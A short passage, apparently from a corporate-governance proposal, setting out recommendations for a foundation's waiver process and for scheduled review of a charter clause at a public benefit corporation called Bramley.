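4. **Keep a waiver that works in practice.** Amylin's lenders approved their waiver within five days of the company's agreement with Bank of America. The foundation should have a similar deadline, perhaps ten working days, and someone on call for urgent security fixes. The contract should name a successor in case the foundation closes. It should also forbid any payment for a waiver, and require the foundation to give written reasons, so that a court can check that it treats old and new directors alike.

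5. **Review the clause on a set date.** The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, including the standards it uses to measure progress. Bramley and the foundation could review the tests on the same schedule and replace any that no longer detect anything useful. The date should fall well outside the season for nominating directors. If a bid or proxy contest is under way when it arrives, they should postpone any change that would help one side.
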